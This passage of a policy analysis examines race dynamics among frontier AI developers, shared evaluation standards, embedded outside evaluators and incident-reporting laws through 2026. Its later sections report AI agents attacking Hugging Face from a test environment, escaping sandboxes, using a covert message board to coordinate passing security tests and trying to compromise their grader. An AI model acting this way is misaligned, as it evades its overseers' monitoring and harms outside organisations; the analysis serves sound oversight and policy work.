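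If theft limits the value of a lead, stronger security makes winning more attractive. A shared security standard would help keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also protect the lead of any developer that had broken a compute cap.

Companies can value a win that does little for anyone else. According to an essay in Time, most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot. Developers could therefore have a reason to race even if winning is unlikely to bring world domination. For example, a company could want to exceed a compute cap just to win customers.

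### Racing ahead of safety

The models so far mostly treat racing as a single decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest it can go, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

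There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at a rate called the hazard, permanently ending both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability C₁ and a rival with capability C₂ earns profits at the rate

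exp(αC₁ − βC₂).

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains more from its own progress (α) than it loses from its rival's (β), so both firms earn more if they advance together. In the RAND model, by contrast, if both countries accelerate, each keeps the same chance of the same prize but faces a higher risk.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace themselves to stay on it, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. With a discount rate of r, each unit of initial profit is worth

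1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race and the hazard is a constant λ, their profits grow faster but may end at any time. The value is then

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

With annual rates of r = 0.25 and α − β = 0.2, and with g = 0.5, joint pacing is worth 6.67. Joint racing is worth 10 if the hazard is 0.05, the same as joint pacing if it is 0.10, and 4 if it is 0.20.

These figures compare what the firms get if they act alike. They don't show whether one would depart from the arrangement, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out which strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. They find two cutoffs. With a constant hazard, the lower one is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.10 here, and the upper one is (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 if α is 0.3 and β is 0.1.

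| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium when α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 6.67 | 5.88 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 4 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.05, either firm can guarantee itself at least 10 by racing, so neither will settle for 6.67. A racing firm sets the frontier itself, so the danger is the same as if both raced, and its rival can't get ahead and reduce its profits. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. An enforcer would have to restrain both firms against their will, to protect everyone else a disaster would harm. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms that cared about the wider losses would be easier to keep at a safe pace.

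At a hazard of 0.12, both firms would be better off if both paced, but racing is also an equilibrium. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gains safety only briefly and loses its lead. This resembles a stag hunt, and credible assurances from both sides could be enough to move them to the safer outcome.

At a hazard of 0.20, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead benefits from slowing to the threshold's pace for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because it gives up growth of 0.15 a year to avoid a hazard of 0.20. The result depends on how much business the firms take from each other. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.3, α − β would still be 0.2, but the upper cutoff would rise to 0.25 and racing could persist.

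Even the pacing strategy doesn't always lead to a safe pace. Suppose the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold. The formulas imply that they would pause for up to about two years to let safety catch up if the hazard were 0.20, but only about seven months if it were 0.12. If safety needed longer, they would race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger throughout. An agreement among developers could therefore become unworkable if they delayed it too long.

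Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.10 to 0.04. Joint pacing would be worth 11.1, and the firms could sustain it even at a hazard of 0.05.

### What rivals cannot see

All of this assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret for L years, until its release. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. The rival can then race too, but only at the same maximum speed, so the lead lasts.

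Between the two cutoffs, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. With α at 0.3 and a hazard of 0.12, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 3.2 years. At a hazard of 0.105, close to the lower cutoff, the maximum is about eight months. Stronger rivalry also shortens the maximum, to about 11 months with α at 0.5, β at 0.3 and a hazard of 0.12.

A disclosure standard can therefore change the incentive to race without limiting anyone's compute. Suppose developers keep models secret for a year, but pacing is sustainable only if rivals learn of them within eight months. Quarterly reports on unreleased models would then make pacing sustainable. A standard that covered only released models would not shorten the delay before rivals learn of a model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer, could shorten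 it.

Disclosure has no such effect when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, because the firms want to race anyway. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a delay of any length, but as long as there is some delay, it remains possible that both firms race, however high the hazard.

The model also assumes that an AI system developed in secret creates neither profit nor danger until its release. The assumption about danger looks weak, because OpenAI's test models attacked Hugging Face from inside a lab environment. The assumption about profit is doubtful too, since a developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research. Danger before release would make secret racing riskier for the firm that tried it, but faster research would make it more rewarding.

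### Three or more developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the strongest reason to expect a prisoner's dilemma among several companies. In its model, three developers race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes 5% of its compute to safety and chooses a fixed share for capabilities research. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a stake worth 1, and they compete for a prize worth 3. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

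In Gan's main example, developers that choose separately put 50% of their compute into capabilities research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined value would cut the research share to 0.06%. The same progress would then take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Putting Gan's figures into the payoff formula shows what a developer gets if it has to choose between that common rule and a 50% research share:

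| | Both rivals keep the rule | One keeps it, one races | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the rule** | 1.59 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| **Developer races** | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet each would get 1.59 if all kept the rule and only 0.48 if all raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the race would probably destroy everything the developers own. A developer that breaks the rule alone raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 39%, but also raises its own chance of the prize from a third to about 96%. A disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, as in the LessWrong model, would outweigh that gain. In Gan's model, however, developers can lose only their own stake and the prize.

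The developers also can't react to each other, because each chooses its research share once. The developer that gets 2.24 races for 18 months while its rivals stay at 0.06%. If the rivals noticed early and raced too, its payoff would move towards 0.48, so the threat of retaliation might keep developers following the rule. Gan leaves detection and response times to a companion paper on verified restraint.

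Gan attributes the developers' speed mainly to the contest for the prize. Under the common rule, developers accept an extra month of delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 reflects its preference for earlier rewards, 0.5 reflects the fact that it bears only part of the hazard its speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest.

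If the prize no longer depended on speed, the research share would fall to 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Ending this contest would therefore achieve 91% of the common rule's reduction. But the contest's share of the reduction falls to 39% if each developer already bears the full hazard of its own research. The contest's average share across the two calculations is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, that average is 44%, and developers' failure to bear the full hazard becomes the larger cause.

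These percentages come from a model with assumed inputs, not from measurements of the AI industry. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that developers choose the assumed 50% research share. The contest has to be strong because nothing else in the model would make them race that fast. If the full-speed race took less than about 13 months, or carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no contest would be strong enough to make developers choose that share. The exercise is more useful for showing how the incentives interact than for estimating their sizes.

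The number of developers also matters. With two, the research share falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four, developers put all the compute not reserved for safety into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. These figures assume that adding developers doesn't by itself increase the total hazard. If each new developer adds its own hazard, each developer's research share may fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples. Two-firm models may therefore understate how hard it is to hold back in an industry with at least four frontier developers.

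One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. These figures are for a permanent commitment, which is a much larger step than Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by a few weeks.

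A standard that improves safety work also preserves most of the incentive to race. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. Developers would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%. If they followed a common rule on speed with the same safety share, the chance would be 4%. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that its audits could make AI safer without slowing the race.

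Publishing research would have a more direct effect. If every developer immediately published all its capabilities findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of what it added to their shared progress. In Gan's model, they would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without an enforcer. The disclosure Fudenberg and Koh have in mind is far less demanding, since it would reveal how capable a model is but not how to build it. Developers could keep their best findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

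Without such openness or a credible threat of retaliation, an enforcer would need very large penalties. A developer would gain more from breaking Gan's rule by raising its research share to 5% than by racing at 50%, because it would still have a long lead and would create less danger. If its rivals stayed at 0.06%, it would get about 2.72. To deter it, the expected penalty would have to exceed 1.13, or about 70% of what the developer would be worth if it complied. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a fine of about $700 billion, even if the enforcer caught every breach. Stopping the extra research before it produced a lead would be a more credible deterrent than fining the company afterwards.

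## Will developers keep common evaluation standards without being forced?

An evaluation standard can include both a method of testing and a duty to act on the results. Developers have good reasons to test their models in the same way, and four of them have already let one outside group assess their models in a single exercise. The record to December 2026 suggests that developers would follow a shared method with little enforcement, as long as they keep some control over what outsiders publish. They have far less reason to hold back a model that does badly, so the duty to act on results needs stronger enforcement.

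### What a protocol has to specify

Results from two developers may not be comparable if one tests a released model and the other a newer one. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so results for released models can be out of date. In its technical document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that its models had recently improved 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later put the figure at 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. A protocol therefore has to specify which version a developer tests, and whether it must test again after more training or a change to the safeguards.

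A common evaluation standard also has to specify elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to bring out what a model can do. If a model completes a hacking task on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. One developer could truthfully report 10% and another 65% for equally capable models. Tools also affect results, because a model that can run code and search the internet will solve problems it couldn't solve from memory.

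Differences in scoring also cause confusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic's figure of 1.7 is a growth rate. Both companies were trying to show how quickly AI research is changing, but nobody can tell from these numbers which company has automated more of it.

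The timing of a test determines which dangers it can catch. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so an evaluation just before release would have come too late. A protocol could require tests during long training runs and before employees start using a model for their own work. It also has to specify what outside assessors may see and who decides what they publish, the two questions that have caused the most conflict between assessors and developers.

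Developers usually work hard to get high scores on benchmarks, but when a test measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they want a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to stop trying early. Developers could all adopt such a test and still have a reason to run it badly. The standard is self-enforcing only if it specifies how much effort the test requires, or if someone without a stake in the result runs it.

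### Why developers would share a method

A shared evaluation method saves developers money because they can run one safety test and send the results to all their large customers, instead of running a different test for each. Insurers could use comparable results to set prices, and regulators could use them without having to learn each company's methods. These are reasons to expect cooperation, but there is little evidence yet of how strongly insurers or customers influence frontier developers.

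There is better evidence that competitors will accept the same assessor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Except where noted, METR reported no redactions that were important to its conclusions. The pilot covered only one month, so it doesn't show that the companies would keep taking part after an embarrassing result.

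OpenAI also says it wants to advance "shared measurement norms across the industry", and it argues that AI companies should be required to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A company that already publishes such figures may want its rivals to face the same obligation.

A duty to act on evaluation results can remove a developer's incentive to take part. Suppose following a protocol costs a developer $10 million a year, and comparable results bring it $30 million through extra sales and cheaper insurance. It gains $20 million by taking part. If a new rule delays the release of any model that fails by three months, a failure would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales. If it sees a 5% chance of failure, the expected cost is $100 million, and it would rather stay out.

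If the developer puts the chance of failure at only 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $10 million and joining is worthwhile. But if the model then fails, keeping the promise costs $2 billion, while breaking it costs $20 million a year in lost benefits, plus any damage to the developer's reputation. A developer can therefore join sincerely and still want to break its promise the first time it applies.

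### What happened to earlier promises

In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was about half of the available points. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

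A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. The second is especially plausible for security, because a company might not want to tell thieves how it protects its models. But customers and rivals can't tell which happened either, so a commitment without a reporting rule gives them little reason to trust the company that made it.

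Developers may abandon more demanding promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Under the policy that replaced it, according to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new promise therefore applies mainly when a large lead makes pausing easy. It may not apply at all when several developers are close together, which is when they are most tempted to neglect safety.

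Anthropic continued to publish risk reports on its own models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic kept publishing assessments while weakening its promise to stop development, which is roughly what one would expect if developers give up information more readily than progress.

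### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessors** | Six METR employees, with other organisations at lower levels of access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
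| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Internal material selected for each assessment |
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed topics, such as one training run |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings | Apollo will publish two reports, but can't freely use what employees say |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

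METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details remain confidential. Other assessors get less access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where assessors investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

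OpenAI's assessors have more specific assignments. A team of six from Apollo Research is spending four months there studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run but could easily miss a problem in another run.

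Under the publishing rules, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it.

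Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thinks the work of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust OpenAI's account of them.

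Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and CNA reports that this makes experts worry about independence. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that depends on this access could still hesitate to criticise a company. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that it doesn't hesitate, and Anthropic gave it more access five months later.

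### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

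The estimate came mostly from an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

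With so wide a range, a developer could choose the analysis that gave the figure it wanted, perhaps 1.1 to reassure a regulator or 2.9 to attract investors. A common protocol could prevent this by fixing the index, the period and the models before anyone saw the results.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, where researchers mostly used the models as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence. Employees answered quickly, and finishing some tasks sooner doesn't make the whole company progress 12 times as fast.

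METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No outsider could have made this criticism without access to the private version.

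The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote the thresholds and decides whether it has reached them. An evaluator can publicly disagree, but that does not give it the power to stop a training run.

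Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have given rivals a roadmap and made the risks worse.

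McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it would also justify withholding almost anything a company wants to hide for commercial reasons. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced for embedded evaluators in October are narrower, and McCandlish says that programme is separate, so the November redactions don't show how the newer terms will work. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's conclusions without making the evidence public.

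### Tests that stop working

Even a protocol that every developer followed honestly would need frequent revision, because models become too capable for the tests to measure. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a person) that the model can complete at a given success rate. This requires some tasks that the model can complete and some that it can't. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that it is very capable but can't estimate an upper limit on its time horizon.

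*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A rule for models with horizons above 24 hours would already have been impossible to apply with any confidence, because the developer could have cited the estimate while a critic cited the upper end of the interval.

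METR published a revised method on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers rate the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

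These tasks may be better evidence of whether AI can take over research than automatically scored coding problems, but they are harder to standardise. Experts have to grade the answers, and they may disagree, change their standards or recognise a particular model's style. A developer would therefore find it easier to dispute a bad result.

Some critics think the existing benchmarks already exaggerate what AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. It finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. The comparison shows that a rule tied to one benchmark could apply too early or too late if the benchmark represents real work poorly. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly,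 because the two sets of tasks differ.

Developers may therefore have to renegotiate the protocol every few months. Each revision gives them a chance to argue for tests that favour their own models, or to delay a test they expect to fail. They would need a standing body, with rules about who votes, that could change the tests quickly.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could have supplied a common protocol, but its published milestones mostly concern how each company supervises itself. Under them, each company would have internal controls on its models, an internal safety monitoring team, an external auditor and an independent board committee.

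Administration officials met the six signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce, by the same day, a process for controls that monitor models' alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is the most weakly worded, saying that the companies "will aim" to have it meet by that date to review compliance.

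The deadlines are close, so anyone will soon be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit is meaningful. The deadline for appointing auditors comes a month before the one for minimum standards, and those standards are internal. If each company writes its own, all six could pass audits that test for different things. The milestones also don't specify what a company must do if its auditor finds a serious problem.

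OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, even though they have less access than METR has at Anthropic. If both arrangements satisfy the Accord, it does little to make assessments comparable. Nvidia, another signatory, mainly sells chips, so its audit may have little in common with a frontier developer's. The Accord fits Barrett's description of an agreement that many parties can join because it requires little of each. It could still be useful if the companies later agreed on common tests and gave their auditors the right to publish.

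### Private standards or law

The best argument for private standards is that they can change quickly. Legislators would struggle to keep up with tests that become obsolete within months, and much of the necessary expertise is inside the companies and a few organisations such as METR. Private bodies can also try different methods before everyone settles on one. If a law had made METR's early 2026 tests the national standard, developers might now be using tests that could no longer measure their best models.

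The argument works for testing methods, which developers mostly want to share anyway, but it is less convincing for access, publication and the duty to act. Companies have negotiated hard over access and publication. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA's source said Anthropic became more open during the talks, so public pressure and negotiation may have had some effect. But a company that grants access voluntarily may later reduce it.

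A law can strengthen a voluntary standard without specifying the tests, as California's SB 53 does. A large developer can face a civil penalty if it doesn't follow the safety framework it has published. But the company decides what to promise in the framework, and it can change it if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a developer that stood to lose $2 billion by delaying a release.

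Illinois and California have also added audits to state law. An audit requirement could stop a company from ending outside scrutiny when the results become inconvenient, but its value depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework may pass a company whose framework is weak, while one who applies a common protocol can compare companies. A company that still chooses and pays its auditor can also look for one that is easy to satisfy.

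A private standards body could revise the tests as models improve, and the law could require developers to use the current version, give assessors the right to publish their conclusions, and set penalties for releasing a model that had failed. The tanker rules worked because inspectors could see whether a ship had the right equipment. A regulator can easily see that a model is on sale, but it will know that the model failed a test only if an assessor is free to report the result.

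## Will developers report their own incidents in a common format?

Outsiders usually learn of a dangerous failure inside an AI company only if the company tells them or the failure does damage elsewhere. A reporting system requires developers to agree on a format, share reports with each other, and disclose their own failures to authorities or the public. Agreeing on a format is a coordination game, and no developer loses much by using the same one as its rivals. Disclosing a failure is harder because it can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, whatever format the developer uses.

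### The form and the definition

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* sets out a general reporting form that governments can adopt while keeping their own rules on how to respond. The OECD began with 88 possible criteria and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. The 29 criteria cover the date and description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the economic sector. They also cover the system's data, model, task and degree of automation. A version for frontier developers should also record whether the model was unreleased.

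California requires much less. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete all four items honestly without mentioning that it had switched off the model's refusals.

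Agreeing on which incidents to report is harder. Four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it still has no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A developer whose models often escape their test environments would prefer a definition that covers only incidents in which someone is hurt, while a developer with few escapes might welcome a broader one.

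Developers' existing incident policies also differ. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared them and found formal incident response plans at OpenAI but no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules that require frontier developers to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026.

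| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Largely the same as California |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
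| **Recipient** | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet a reporting duty in the EU's AI Act, and they can be fined for breaking the Act. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and EU officials must protect trade secrets. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. But California's SB 53 gives developers no immunity for what they report, and the state's attorney general may pass reports to other agencies and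 the federal government.

OpenAI did not have to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. The state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

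The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. It exempts evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system, for example, but a researcher had challenged it to do so as a test. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, but it did not ask them to leave the test environment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Arguably, this was deception that OpenAI had to report. The state's reading may still be correct, but a category this vague leaves the developer to decide whether its own failure qualifies.

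The EU code is clearer because it names cyberattacks and gives developers five days to report them. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and about 95% of OpenAI's agents were running an internal research model.

### How the 2026 incidents came out

Hugging Face found and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were likely involved.

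| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | 46 |

OpenAI took nine days to discover the problem and one day to announce it. The announcement would have met all three deadlines in the laws, because each runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Such deadlines don't address slow detection, and could even reward a company for not looking too closely. OpenAI later asked for a rule that would help with detection. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that on 22 August the company urged California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen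 its AI safety laws* reports that it wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security.

The quick announcement is weak evidence that developers disclose voluntarily, because Hugging Face had already described an attack with more than 17,000 automated actions, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. On 20 July, OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. This disclosure is weak evidence too, because the post was on an outside site and OpenAI could expect close scrutiny that day, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

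OpenAI's first announcement also left out much of what happened. It described an attack by a combination of models, while KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that METR's investigation described 1,200 agents that used a covert message board to discuss how to pass security tests. California lets developers amend their first report but doesn't require them to, while the EU code requires follow-up reports and a final one. A common format would be more useful if developers also had to file follow-up reports, since they rarely know all the facts in the first few days.

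Other incidents took longer to reach the public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these misconfigured tests to April, at least three months earlier. OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days before Anthropic's, which may have made it easier, or more urgent, for Anthropic to come forward.

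In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that the company's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the news about Hugging Face. If both refer to the same incident, the public learned of it at least three weeks after it happened.

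These cases can't show how many incidents developers didn't disclose. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others may also have had failures without disclosing them.

### What disclosure can cost

OpenAI's announcement quickly brought it legal trouble. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company (City & State Pennsylvania, *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November.

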